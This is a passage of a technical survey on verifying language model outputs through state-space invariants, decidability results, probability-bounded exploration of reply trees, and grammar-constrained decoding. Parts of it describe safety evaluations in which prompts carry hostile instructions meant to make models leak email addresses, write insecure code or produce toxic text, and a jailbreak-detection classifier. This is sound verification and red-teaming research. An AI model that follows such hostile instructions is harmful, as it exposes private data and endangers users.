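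Humphries and Midgley trained two small models on one day of stock-market order data. Each model has two blocks with 2,048 memory numbers per block, so the invariant gives a range for each of 4,096 numbers, compared with at most eight memory units in the work of Jacoby and colleagues. Humphries and Midgley also checked the averaging argument and the normalisation bound in Isabelle, a program that verifies each step of a proof. The ranges come from ordinary Python code that they tested but did not verify.

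The invariant depends on details of the model:

- **The released code.** Mamba's released implementations replace the factor 1 − a in the input term with λΔ, which is larger. The region then grows by a factor of λΔ / (1 − a), or about 1.05 if λΔ is 0.1 and about 5 if λΔ is 5. The proof therefore needs an upper limit on Δ.
- **Rounding.** In the 16-bit format bfloat16, gates just below 1 round to exactly 1. This happened to the slowest memory numbers of one model, and the update was then no longer an average.
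- **Newer gates.** *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) compares several successors. Negative Mamba allows gates between −1 and 1, which still shrink the memory. An adaptive unitary model uses complex gates of size exactly 1, which rotate the memory without shrinking it, so the argument above gives no bounded region. Mamba-3 also has complex gates, and Humphries and Midgley's theorem does not cover it.

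### How loose the bounds become

Humphries and Midgley used these ranges to bound how far a small change in the input can move the memory. They compared two runs of one memory number from the same start. If the timescales always agree to within 1%, and c is the same in both runs and stays between −1 and 1, the two memories never differ by more than 0.02. The differences don't accumulate, because a step with a tiny timescale hardly changes the memory, so a 1% error in that timescale hardly matters. They also constructed runs that differ by close to 0.01, so the best possible bound under these assumptions is at least about half of theirs.

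For a whole block, the bounds are far too loose to be useful. A change of one millionth in the normalised input could move the output of one block by about 9, according to the bound. The largest changes that Humphries and Midgley could find with gradient attacks were between 300,000 and 3 million times smaller than the bounds. For the same block, they also compared the bound after each stage of the computation with the largest change that random perturbations produced:

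| After this stage | Bound divided by largest change found |
|---|---|
| Input to the memory update | 8.2 |
| The value c | 537 |
| Memory | 15,400 |
| Readout from the memory | 324,000 |
| Output of the block | 46.5 million |

Random perturbations miss the worst case, so these ratios overstate how loose the bounds are, but most of the looseness is real. When Humphries and Midgley computed bounds around one known input instead of all possible inputs, the bounds were at most 12.7 times what the attacks found. An inductive step needs bounds that hold for every input the invariant allows.

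Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, uses a network without gates. It reads a comment of up to 64 words and classifies it as toxic or not. It has eight memory numbers, which it updates by multiplying them by a fixed matrix and adding the input. If the absolute values in each row of the matrix sum to less than 1, the interval for each memory number settles at a finite width. Thapliyal penalised larger sums in training and obtained a largest row sum of 0.998, which limits the intervals after 64 steps to about 60 times the width added in one step. Without the penalty, the largest row sum was 1.091 and the limit is about 2,900 times that width.

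Thapliyal then allowed every number in each word's vector to shift by up to 0.0001. With the penalty, 59% of correctly classified comments provably kept their classification, compared with 41% without it. For shifts of up to 0.001, the shares were 26% with the penalty and 0.3% without it. Even a typing error usually moves a word's vector by more than 0.0001.

Thapliyal also claims that a row sum below 1 is necessary for bounded intervals, which is too strong. The matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0) has a row sum of 2, yet it erases every input after two steps. The method does not extend directly to Mamba, whose gates depend on the input. Neither Thapliyal nor Humphries and Midgley verified a released language model.

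### From a bounded memory to a claim about text

A region that contains every possible memory may also contain memories that lead to a bad token. Suppose the model from the scalar example writes a forbidden token whenever h is above 8. The region from −10 to 10 is inductive, but it includes 8.5, so it doesn't prove that the forbidden token never appears. If the inputs can be anything between −1 and 1, the token can appear, because 16 inputs of 1 in a row bring h to 8.15.

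In generated text, however, the inputs are the model's own tokens. Suppose that "up" is the input 1 and "down" is the input −1, and that under greedy decoding the model writes "up" when h is at most 6, "down" when h is between 6 and 8, and the forbidden token above 8. The region from 0 to 6.4 is now inductive, because a memory between 0 and 6 leads to a value between 1 and 6.4, and a memory between 6 and 6.4 leads to a value between 4.4 and 4.76. The region lies below 8, so a model that starts at 0 never writes the forbidden token.

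This proof used a description of which token the model writes at each memory value. For a trained model, that description has to come from the network itself. A verifier could check, for each token in the vocabulary, whether any memory in the region both allows the decoder to choose that token and moves outside the region after the token is written. A vocabulary of 50,000 would require 50,000 queries, each about a network of fixed size. But each query would cover the entire language model, with ranges as wide as those that made Humphries and Midgley's bounds so loose.

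The invariant also has to hold for every memory that a permitted prompt can produce, because the model does not control the prompt. For example, a prompt of 16 "up" tokens would put h at 8.15 before the reply begins. Under plain sampling, the model can generate those 16 tokens itself, which makes the claim false again.

The proofs for recurrent networks had three advantages: a state of fixed size, inputs from a narrow known set, and requirements in the form of linear inequalities. A model without attention also has a fixed-size state. Layer normalisation and the finite vocabulary restrict its inputs to a known set, but the set is wide because any token can replace any other. Some requirements become linear inequalities, such as one token always outscoring another under greedy decoding. To detect a phone number, which takes several tokens, the state would also need a record of how much of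 the number the model has just written, which is easy to add. A fixed-size memory does not help with requirements such as "the reply is not cruel".

### Deciding what a fixed memory can do

A fixed-size memory at a fixed precision, like a limited window, has finitely many possible contents, so questions about it are decidable in principle. A memory of 1,000 16-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible contents. The memory of the order-data models, which holds 4,096 32-bit numbers, has 2¹³¹⁰⁷², as many as there are binary codes for the 8,192-token window discussed earlier.

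Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, study the problem of deciding whether any input text makes a given model output "accept". Many verification questions reduce to this one. For example, a model rejects every text containing a suspicious symbol exactly when a second model, built to accept only the texts that break this rule, accepts nothing.

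| Assumption | Gates that depend on the input (Mamba) | Constant gates (S4, an earlier model) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Precision that grows with the logarithm of the length | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Fixed number of bits | PSPACE-complete | In PSPACE |
| At most n tokens, problem size counted as n | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| At most n tokens, problem size counted as the digits of n | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME | NP-hard, in NEXPTIME |

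NP-complete problems have solutions that are quick to check, but no known method finds them quickly in every case. NEXPTIME contains the problems that can be solved by guessing a solution and checking it in exponential time.

Alsmann and Lange prove undecidability much as Cui and colleagues did for the queue system, but with a counter machine in place of a Turing machine. They build a small model that accepts only a correct record of a halting run. One layer adds up the changes to each counter. Another recovers the previous entry with the update h = h/4 + x. For the inputs 1, 0, 1, h is 1, then 0.25, then 1.0625. Subtracting the current input at the second step leaves 0.25, so the previous input was 1. At the third step it leaves 0.0625, so the previous input was 0. A last layer counts mistakes.

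With L layers, d numbers per layer and b bits per number, the model has at most 2^(Ldb) possible states. If it accepts a very long text, some state must have repeated, and deleting the tokens between the two occurrences gives a shorter text that the model also accepts. Alsmann and Lange conclude that a model that accepts any text accepts one of at most 2^(2Ldb) tokens. A search can therefore guess a text one token at a time. As with the sliding window, it stores only the current state and a counter, which take 2 and 4 kilobytes for a state of 1,000 16-bit numbers. Deciding whether the model accepts any text is still PSPACE-hard for Mamba-style gates, even with six bits per number.

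The same search works for generated text. It guesses the prompt freely, then at each step of the reply guesses only among the tokens that the decoder could choose. The current memory determines which tokens those are. The search needs no limit on the text's length, whereas the corresponding result for a transformer required a limited window. But fixed memory does not make the other cases much easier. Alsmann and Lange note that Sälzer and colleagues found similar complexity for transformer encoders, which read a whole text at once.

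### What a fixed memory cannot compute

The forgetting that keeps the memory in a bounded region also limits what the model can compute. Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026) prove in *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* that a model with Mamba-style gates and fixed precision cannot determine whether a string of a's has even length. When the same letter keeps repeating, the output must eventually stop changing. In the scalar example, repeated inputs of 1 give memory values of 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, rising towards 10 until rounding holds the memory at one value. After that, an even and an odd number of letters leave the same memory.

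A constant matrix can solve this task by swapping two memory numbers at every step, so that (1, 0) becomes (0, 1) and then (1, 0) again. But a swap does not shrink the numbers, so if inputs of up to 1 can also arrive at every step, the numbers can grow forever and no bounded region is an invariant. Counting causes the same problem. Alsmann and colleagues show that models whose precision grows with the logarithm of the length can recognise strings made of equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in that order. The counters in such a model must not decay or stop at a limit.

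Models with Mamba-style gates and fixed precision can still recognise many patterns that depend on order, such as "b has occurred, and c has not occurred since". *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) shows that they can also recognise hierarchical structure of limited depth, such as brackets nested up to a fixed number of levels. That may be enough for most programs that people write. But a fixed-precision model is a finite automaton, so it cannot recognise correct nesting at every depth.

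Limited recall is probably a bigger drawback in practice. To repeat any text exactly after reading it, a model must store a different memory for each text, or it would give the same answer for two different texts. A memory of 1,000 16-bit numbers holds 16,000 bits, and a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 needs about 15.6 bits, so this model cannot repeat some texts longer than about 1,025 tokens. Real models have larger memories, but any fixed size has such a limit, whereas a transformer can look back at the text.

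### Hybrids and their growing cache

Most released models that use fixed-size memories therefore keep some attention. Falcon Mamba 7B, a 2024 model cited by *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling* (2025), has none, but later releases in the research literature are mainly hybrids. *The Key Handoff* (2026) cites Nemotron-H, a 2025 family from NVIDIA that combines Mamba with a transformer. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) cites Falcon-H1, a 2025 model that mixes Mamba heads with attention heads. *HydraHead* (2026) cites two hybrids from 2026, Nemotron 3 Super and Olmo Hybrid.

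Tan and colleagues examined 59 releases from 14 families of language models, up to September 2026, and found that designs mixing different kinds of layer are becoming more common. They also compared 11 of the best-performing open models and concluded that looking up individual past tokens still plays a role in them.

A hybrid model can have few attention layers. Jamba, a 2024 hybrid, has about one full-attention layer for every seven Mamba layers, according to Tan and colleagues. If its layers were the size of GPT-2 small's, each group of eight would add 1,536 numbers to the cache per token, compared with 12,288 if all eight used attention. The cache would still grow at every step, so a verifier would again face a different network at each length.

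Griffin and Samba, two other hybrids, limit attention to a window of recent tokens. Their caches stop growing once the window is full, so their state does have a fixed size. But with a window of 1,000 tokens and layers the size of GPT-2 small's, each attention layer would store about 1.5 million numbers, and an invariant would have to cover all of them as well as the recurrent memory.

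## Checking generation to a bounded depth and bounding probabilities

Without an invariant, a verifier can still explore the tree of possible replies to one prompt, down to a limited depth. It can't follow every branch, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 125 trillion three-token replies. But the model gives the probability of every branch, so the verifier can calculate the total probability of the branches it hasn't explored. This method measures the model's output without changing it, unlike constrained decoding, which removes forbidden tokens.

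### A tree three tokens deep

Suppose the prompt is "The meeting is on", the reply must not name Friday, and the decoder samples from the model's own probabilities. The verifier runs the model three times:

| Reply so far | Probabilities of the next token |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | Monday 0.6, Friday 0.3, all others 0.1 |
| Monday | end token 0.7, or 0.2, all others 0.1 |
| Monday or | Friday 0.5, Tuesday 0.4, all others 0.1 |

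The probability of a prefix is the product of the probabilities along its path, so "Monday or" has probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The three runs divide the total probability of 1 as follows:

- Replies that name Friday have at least 0.36, which is 0.3 for "Friday" and 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.06 for "Monday or Friday". No later token can undo the violation, so the verifier doesn't need to know how these replies continue.
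- The finished reply "Monday" has 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and meets the requirement.
- The remaining 0.22 is unresolved. It consists of 0.048 for "Monday or Tuesday", which might continue with "or Friday", and 0.1 + 0.06 + 0.012 for the other tokens.

The probability that the reply meets the requirement is therefore at least 0.42 and at most 0.42 + 0.22 = 0.64. The bounds started at 0 and 1, and the runs narrowed them to 0 and 0.7, then to 0.42 and 0.7, and finally to 0.42 and 0.64. Another run can only move probability out of the unresolved part, so the bounds never get wider.

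The verifier can prove that the model can name Friday by finding one branch where it does, but proving that it can't would require bringing the unresolved probability down to zero.

Longer replies make this harder. If the explored tokens hold 99% of the probability at every step, the explored branches together hold 37% of the total probability after 100 tokens and 0.004% after 1,000.

### Keeping only the likeliest tokens

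*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) builds such trees with a tool called LLMCHECKER. At each prefix, the tool keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold α or it has kept k of them. It sends the rest of the probability to a single terminal state and stops after L tokens. The approach relies on models concentrating their probability on a few tokens. Across 153 prompts, the three most likely tokens held more than 90% of the probability on average for Google's Gemma models, while Llama 2 spread its probability more widely.

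An ordinary program gives each state a whole number computed from its text, such as a count of gendered words, a sentiment score or a similarity to a protected passage. The user asks questions in PCTL, a logic for statements about probability and time. F means "eventually" and G means "always", so P(F gender > 0) is the probability that the text leans male at some point. A standard model checker, Storm, computes the answers from the tree. With L = 5, "eventually" means "within five tokens". A five-token text is enough to show that such a property is false, so it is no longer a liveness property.

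For the prompt "The player won because", with α = 0.8, k = 15 and L = 5, Gross and colleagues report these results:

| Model | States | Leans male | Leans female |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 94 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Gemma-2B | 16,913 | 0.0020 | 0.0001 |
| Genstruct-7B | 28,528 | 0.0224 | 0.0011 |
| Llama-2-7b | 188,108 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 |
| Mistral-7B | 255,085 | 0.0365 | 0.0030 |

The state counts are for the male query. Building the tree for Mistral-7B took more than six hours, and answering that query took about seven more. Another test used the opening words of *Lolita* to look for copied text. The probability that the text was more than 90% similar to the original after five more tokens was 0.33 for Gemma-7B and 0.06 for Gemma-2B.

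These figures are exact only for the truncated process. With α = 0.8, the kept branches may hold as little as 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the probability after five tokens, and less if k shortens the list. The kept texts have their original probabilities, so each figure is a lower bound for the full model. But Gross and colleagues give no upper bounds, so the zeros for Gemma-7B don't show that it never generates gendered text.

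Truncation can also distort comparisons between models. A readability test used α = 0.6, k = 3 and ten tokens, which may leave less than 1% of the probability in the tree. The text stayed above the readability threshold with probability 0.0158 for Gemma-2B and 0 for Llama-2-7b. Gross and colleagues conclude that Gemma's text is slightly more readable. But Llama may also score lower because it spreads its probability over more tokens, which leaves less of it in the tree.

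### Accounting for the pruned text

The same three researchers later added an upper bound. In the trees that Spieker and colleagues build, every path ends in one of four *sinks*, states that a run never leaves:

- success, if the model ends a well-formed output;
- low probability, if the next token has a probability below 0.5% or the whole path falls below 0.0001;
- invalid, if the text breaks the required format;
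- truncated, if the output has not ended after 20 tokens.

The four shares add up to 1. If we treat any reply that names Friday as invalid, the shares in the meeting example are 0.42 for success, 0.172 for low probability, 0.36 for invalid and 0.048 for truncated.

Their soundness theorem concerns properties of finished outputs. The true probability of such a property is at least the total probability of the successful outputs that have it. It is at most this lower bound plus the other three shares, because all the text that the tool stopped following might have had the property. The upper bound can leave out the invalid share, since no continuation repairs a malformed prefix. For the meeting example, this again gives bounds of 0.42 and 0.64.

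The tool can then refine the tree by repeatedly expanding the five most probable pruned branches and recomputing the bounds. On 50 inputs to one version of the model described below, five rounds reduced the median low-probability share from 0.048 to 0.035. For a version with much less training, the median fell only from 0.929 to 0.919, because the probability was spread over too many branches.

That model is a small GPT-2 with a vocabulary of 53 tokens. It reads six features of a machine part and writes the manufacturing operations needed to make it. Its developers trained eight versions on different fractions of the 7,840 possible parts. A valid plan has one operation that gives the part its shape, then any number of refining operations, then any number of finishing operations. Spieker and colleagues built a tree for every test part:

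| Parts used for training | Test accuracy | Average success share | Parts with a correctly ordered plan at least 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.8% | 0.128 | 0% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 0.845 | 25.2% |
| 15% | 100% | 0.907 | 57.6% |
| 30% | 100% | 0.949 | 97.1% |
| 70% | 100% | 0.974 | 100% |

The last column uses lower bounds, so the true percentages may be higher. Test accuracy, which compares only the model's single greedy output with a reference plan, is the same for the last three versions. But for the version trained on 15% of the parts, 9.3% of the probability lies in texts that the tool did not follow to the end.

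The tool stopped before those texts were finished, so the theorem doesn't establish whether they are valid, although Spieker and colleagues describe them as valid alternative plans that are each improbable. Lowering the thresholds for the best version moved some of them into the success category and raised its share from about 97.5% to 98.1%, but about 1.9% remained unexplored.

The same limit applies to violations. For models trained on at least 10% of the parts, none of the explored plans had its operations in the wrong order, but Spieker and colleagues note that this doesn't certify that such plans are impossible. The model trained on 1% of the parts did produce violations, and the tool can extract the most probable one. If a branch with probability p has length −log p, the shortest path to a violation is the most probable one, because adding lengths corresponds to multiplying probabilities.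 For one part, this was a plan with probability 0.0035 that started with grinding, a finishing operation.

The trees can also be used to predict how well repeated sampling would work. If one sample is acceptable with probability P, at least one of N samples is acceptable with probability 1 − (1 − P)ᴺ. For the 1% version at temperature 0.5, this formula gave a 56% chance that ten samples include the reference plan, whereas greedy decoding found it for 47% of parts. At temperature 1, the chance fell to 20%.

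The other system is a GPT-2 model with 87 million parameters that writes molecules as strings of characters. Its vocabulary has about 2,700 tokens. With the same thresholds, checking it required an average of 13,150 states per prompt, about 800 times as many as for a well-trained planner, and took about nine minutes per prompt. An external chemistry program, RDKit, checked whether each finished string described a possible molecule. For 110 of the 200 prompts, no explored string did. For the other 90, the total probability of finished strings was 0.248 on average and that of valid molecules was 0.084, so about two thirds of the finished probability was on impossible molecules.

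These results again describe only the explored part. Spieker and colleagues attribute the remaining uncertainty mainly to the limit of 20 tokens, but their figures don't support this. Truncated text had an average probability of only 0.018 across all prompts, so for the 90 prompts with a valid molecule, at least 70% of the probability must have gone to the low-probability or invalid sinks.

### Exploring the most probable text first

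Suresh and colleagues' tool, BEAVER, always expands the most probable unresolved prefix. The meeting example followed this order, expanding "Monday" (0.6) before "Monday or" (0.12). As in that example, the lower bound is the total probability of the finished replies found so far that pass the test, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of the violations confirmed so far. Both bounds are valid after every run of the model, so the user can stop at any time.

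BEAVER stops by itself when no unresolved prefix has a probability above a chosen tolerance ε. Suresh and colleagues prove that no other order of expanding prefixes reaches this point in fewer runs. Adding a token never makes a prefix more probable, so if a prefix is above ε, all the shorter prefixes it extends are too. Any method must therefore expand every prefix above ε, and BEAVER expands only those.

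Reaching a given tolerance ε takes a modest number of model runs. A reply has only one prefix of each length, so fewer than 1/ε prefixes of the same length can have a probability above ε. For ε = 0.001 and replies of up to 32 tokens, that means fewer than 32,000 runs. The bounds can still be loose, because 400 unresolved prefixes of probability 0.001 would together leave 40% of the probability undecided.

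The latest version needs only a test for finished replies, whereas an earlier one needed a test that could judge every prefix. As a shortcut, the latest version also checks prefixes when later tokens can't undo a violation. In the meeting example, this lets the tool count 0.3 of the probability as violating as soon as the model writes "Friday". Otherwise, it would have to follow every continuation of "Friday" to its end.

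Suresh and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, with 300 prompts each. Most of the prompts combined an ordinary request with instructions designed to provoke a violation:

- Privacy: the reply must not contain any of 3,294 email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails.
- Code security: a completion in C or C++ must not match a set of patterns for insecure code.
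- Toxicity: a classifier must not give the reply, or any prefix of it, a toxicity score of 0.5 or more.

Including prefixes in the toxicity rule makes it a safety property, so the shortcut is valid. It also means a reply with a toxic prefix counts as toxic even if its later words would have lowered the score.

BEAVER certifies a prompt as risky if its bounds show that the probability of a violation is above 10%, and as safe if they show that it is at most 10%. Otherwise the prompt stays undecided. The baseline verifier samples complete replies and adds the probability of each new one to its bounds. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky as the baseline did across the five models, with 4.4 times fewer runs. For Gemma-3-12B, it found 281 risky prompts and the baseline found 52. On code security, BEAVER certified 1.2 times as many prompts as risky. On the short privacy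 replies, the two verifiers reached similar verdicts, but the baseline needed 13 times as many runs.

Sampling is wasteful here because each sample requires generating a full reply, and repeating an earlier reply adds nothing. When a prefix is already toxic, BEAVER counts the probability of all its continuations at once, whereas the baseline counts only the reply it drew. This probably explains part of the difference on toxicity.

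Even so, the bounds can be wide. On toxicity, Qwen2.5-14B reached the tolerance on every prompt, but the bounds on the probability of an acceptable reply averaged 0.004 and 0.394. The bounds were tight enough to certify 262 prompts as risky, but they cannot rank two models whose intervals overlap. Certifying a prompt as safe is harder because finished, acceptable replies must account for at least 90% of the probability. For Gemma-3-12B, only one of 300 toxicity prompts met this standard.

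### Certificates from sampling

Sampling gives a different, statistical guarantee. Suppose we draw 29 independent replies to a prompt and none breaks the rule. A model that breaks it at least 10% of the time would pass with probability at most 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, so we can conclude with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 10%. For replies of 32 tokens, this takes at most 928 runs of the model, well within the 2,500 runs that BEAVER's baseline was allowed.

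The baseline made no such inference, because Suresh and colleagues wanted bounds that hold with certainty. The factor of 7.6 therefore doesn't show that BEAVER needs less computation than statistical testing. Unlike statistical testing, though, BEAVER can't give a wrong verdict on a prompt because of an unlucky sample.

Sampling also works better for long replies. A reply of 10,000 tokens takes 10,000 runs of the model, but a given number of long replies supports the same conclusion as the same number of short ones, whereas the share of the probability that a tree can cover shrinks with length. Sampling also works on models behind an API, because it doesn't need access to the model's probabilities. But showing that violations are rare takes many samples. After n replies without a violation, the 95% upper confidence limit on the violation rate is about 3/n, so supporting a rate below one in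 a million would take about three million replies without a violation.

According to Suresh and colleagues, most earlier certificates for language models are statistical. They name a 2026 method by Nazeri and others as the closest to their own. The 2026 method proves a lower bound on the probability of harmful text, so it can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe.

The two approaches can be combined. To make a claim about many prompts, Suresh and colleagues define a distribution that pairs each request with 100 to 200 hostile sets of instructions, and draw 300 prompts from it for each task. BEAVER's verdict on each prompt is certain, so only the choice of prompts adds statistical error. Gemma-3-12B was risky on 281 of the 300 toxicity prompts, which supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that at least 90% of the whole distribution is risky. For Qwen3-4B, the bound was only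 14%. Across all models, the bound was at least 27% on code security and at least 42% on privacy. The paper's introduction gives 42% for all three tasks, but the detailed results support it only for privacy. The claims also don't cover new styles of attack, because they apply only to the hostile instructions in the collection.

For models that write a chain of thought, Suresh and colleagues sampled the chain and applied BEAVER to the answer that followed. They drew 50 chains for each of ten prompts per task from two reasoning models. When a chain contained secure draft code, BEAVER still certified the answer as risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. For toxicity, answers were rarely risky after the chain decided to refuse (5.8% and 3.0% of cases). Reading the chain is therefore a poor substitute for checking the answer, at least for code.

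### One prompt, one decoding rule, a finite depth

Each of these trees gives a true result about the texts that can follow one prompt, but changing a single word of the prompt can change the result. Gross and colleagues replaced "player" in their prompt with "athlete", "champ", "contestant" or "jock" and found significantly higher probabilities of male-leaning text for the first two than for the others. The manufacturing planner is unusual because it has only 7,840 possible inputs, so a computer could build a tree for each one. A chat model has too many possible prompts for this.

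The decoding rule matters just as much. In the meeting example, plain sampling names Friday with a probability between 0.36 and 0.58. If the decoder keeps only the two likeliest tokens at each step, the same three runs bound the probability between 0.42 and 0.48. Greedy decoding always writes "Monday" and stops, so it never names Friday. Spieker and colleagues found that, for two well-trained planners at temperatures up to 1, at least 97% of parts kept a correctly ordered plan with probability 0.9 or more. This share dropped sharply at temperature 1.3. BEAVER's certificates cover only temperature 1.

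A decoding rule that gives most tokens zero probability can make the whole tree small enough to explore. If every branch ends before the depth limit and the tool has pruned nothing, the unresolved probability is zero. The verifier can then prove, without induction, that a violation never occurs for that prompt. This is how Iturbide and colleagues listed the five numbers that GPT-2 could finish.

Unlike an inductive invariant, a bounded check that leaves branches open does not cover what happens below them. BEAVER treats a reply as finished when it reaches the length limit, which is 16 tokens for privacy prompts. A model certified as safe on a privacy prompt could therefore still write one of the listed addresses from the seventeenth token on.

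## Grammar masks as invariants enforced at each token

In constrained decoding, before the model chooses each token, software removes the candidates that would break a stated rule. The rule is usually a *grammar*, a finite set of definitions that determines which texts are valid, such as the syntax of a programming language. The rule therefore holds as an invariant by construction, for every prompt and reply length, and the proof requires no analysis of the network.

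### The mask and its proof

The *mask* is the list of permitted and forbidden tokens at one step. Let us call a reply *extendable* if it is already a valid text or some continuation would make it one. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) defines the mask by two rules:

- The mask permits an ordinary token exactly when adding it leaves the reply extendable.
- The mask permits the end token exactly when the reply is already a valid text.

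The software gives each forbidden token a score of minus infinity. The softmax turns this into a probability of exactly zero and leaves the relative probabilities of the permitted tokens unchanged. The loop becomes:

```
reply = ""
repeat:
    p     = model(prompt + reply)
    token = choose(p, mask(reply))   # permitted tokens only
    if token is the end token: stop
    reply = reply + token
```

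"The reply is extendable" is an inductive invariant of this loop:

- Initiation: the empty reply is extendable as long as the grammar has at least one valid text.
- Consecution: the mask permits only those ordinary tokens that keep the reply extendable, so adding one preserves the invariant.
- Safety: the loop stops only at the end token, which the mask permits only on a valid text. Every reply that ends is therefore valid.

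The proof uses no fact about p, so it holds for any weights, temperature or prompt, including a prompt designed to make the model misbehave. Consecution is a claim about ordinary code here, not about the whole network as it was for the phone number. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives a formal version of the proof and shows that the mask depends only on which texts are valid, not on how the grammar is written.

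The rule for the end token is enough by itself to make every finished reply valid. The rule for ordinary tokens keeps the reply from reaching a point where no valid ending exists. Neither rule guarantees that the reply ends, and Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stay Within Your Bounds* that a reply can still be invalid if a length limit cuts it off.

### The parser's state

A *parser* is a program that reads a text and checks it against a grammar. It doesn't reread the whole text for each new token, because it keeps a summary of what it has read. Here is a small grammar for nested lists:

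```
list  = "(" ")"    or  "(" items ")"
items = value      or  value "," items
value = "1"        or  list
```

The valid texts include, (1) and ((1),1). Suppose the vocabulary consists of `(`, `((`, `)`, `))`, `1`, `,` and the end token. The parser's state is the number of open lists and what it read last. Here are the five steps that produce the text ((1)):

| Step | Reply so far | Open lists | Last read | Permitted tokens | Choice |
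|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | 0 | nothing | `(` `((` | `((` |
| 2 | `((` | 2 | an opening | `(` `((` `)` `))` `1` | `1` |
| 3 | `((1` | 2 | a value | `,` `)` `))` | `)` |
| 4 | `((1)` | 1 | a value | `,` `)` | `)` |
| 5 | `((1))` | 0 | a value | end token | end token |

At steps 3 and 4 the parser has just read a value, but `))` is valid only at step 3, where two lists are open.

The replies `(1` and `((1),(),1` both leave the parser with one open list and a value just read, so they have the same mask now and after any further tokens added to both. A transformer's cache would differ between the two replies. The parser thus supplies the compact state that the transformer lacks. The cache influences which permitted token the decoder chooses, but not which tokens are permitted.

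The parser's state is small but unbounded, because the number of open lists has no limit. For a richer grammar, the parser replaces this number with a *stack*, which records the unfinished structures from innermost to outermost, such as "a list inside an object inside a list". The stack grows with the depth of nesting, not the length of the text, so a 10,000-token reply that never nests more than five levels deep needs only a few entries.

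### Computing the mask

The simplest way to compute a mask is to run the parser on every token in the vocabulary, which has about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and about 262,000 for Gemma 3. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *XGrammar*, measured 66 milliseconds per mask for this approach, whereas the model needed about 6 milliseconds per token in their serving tests. Grammar engines, the programs that compute masks, therefore do as much of this work as possible before generation starts.

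A finite automaton can check any format without unlimited nesting. For "0." followed by one or more digits, the automaton needs four states: nothing read, "0" read, the point read, and at least one digit read. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes Willard and Louf's Outlines, which uses an automaton over the model's vocabulary. For each state, we can test every token once in advance and store the ones that fit. After the point, for example, "7" and "42" fit but "." does not. Computing a mask is then a lookup that takes constant time on average per token. But the list grammar allows nesting of every depth, which no finite automaton can check.

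**Cached masks for a stack.** Dong and colleagues' engine, XGrammar, handles *context-free grammars*, whose rules can refer to themselves, as `list` does above. Because infinitely many stacks are possible, XGrammar stores a partial mask for each position that can be at the top of the stack, rather than a mask for each stack. In the list grammar, after a value inside a list, the parser can accept `,` and `)` and must reject `1`, whatever is below the top. Only `))` depends on the rest of the stack, so XGrammar checks it during generation.

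For Llama 3.1 and a JSON grammar, the validity of 1,134 tokens depended on the rest of the stack. XGrammar reduces this number to 120 by computing in advance what can follow each structure. If our vocabulary had a token `)1`, the engine could reject it everywhere, because only a comma or another closing bracket can follow a list inside a list. This and other improvements cut the time per mask from 66 milliseconds to 0.018. The CPU can also compute the mask while the GPU runs the model.

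**Tokens that don't match the grammar's symbols.** Parsers for programming languages usually read *terminals*, such as names, numbers and keywords, which a program called a lexer forms by grouping characters. A model's token may contain part of a terminal or several terminals at once.

Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, illustrate this with two terminals. B is an a followed by one or more b's, C is an a followed by one or more c's, and a valid text alternates B, C, B, C. Suppose the reply so far is "ab":

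- The token "b" makes the current B longer, so it is valid.
- The token "ac" ends the B and starts a C, so it is valid.
- The token "ab" ends the B and starts another B, so it is invalid.
- The token "a" ends the B and starts a terminal that could become either B or C. The mask has to permit it, because C is possible.

Park and colleagues' engine, GreatGramma, precomputes a table of the terminal sequences that each token could produce from each lexer state. During generation, the parser checks which sequences are valid, and the engine looks up the tokens that produce them. Many tokens produce the same sequence, so the parser has less to check than if it handled each token separately. An earlier engine, SynCode, takes much longer to precompute a similar table because it covers all sequences up to a fixed length, including those that no token can produce. DOMINO builds a tree of sequences but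 has to go through all of it at every step. XGrammar works on bytes and needs no lexer.

*Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents PSC, an engine that checks no individual tokens during generation. Li, Dong and colleagues prove that, for each token, a finite automaton can determine from the parser's stack whether the token is valid. For `))` in the list grammar, the automaton only has to find two open lists. PSC merges the automata for all tokens into one, which reads the stack once and selects a stored mask. The list grammar has infinitely many parser states but only seven different masks. PSC handles only *deterministic* grammars, in which the parser never has to follow two possible readings at once, but these include the grammars of most programming languages.

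### Speed

The table gives timings for a simplified Java grammar with Llama 3's vocabulary. The figures for Outlines, SynCode and GreatGramma come from Park and colleagues, and the others from Li and colleagues. The two teams used different computers, but Li and colleagues measured 21 milliseconds per mask for GreatGramma, close to Park and colleagues' 25. The table also includes LLGuidance and Formatron. LLGuidance arranges the vocabulary as a tree, so rejecting `))` also rejects every longer token that starts with it. Formatron, described in *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* by Sun, Wei and colleagues (2025), discards parser states it no longer needs.

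| Engine | Preparation | Time per mask |
|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 2.5 seconds | 13.7 seconds |
| Formatron | not reported | 394 ms |
| XGrammar | not reported | 310 ms |
| SynCode | 38 minutes | 49 ms |
| GreatGramma | 2.8 minutes | 25 ms |
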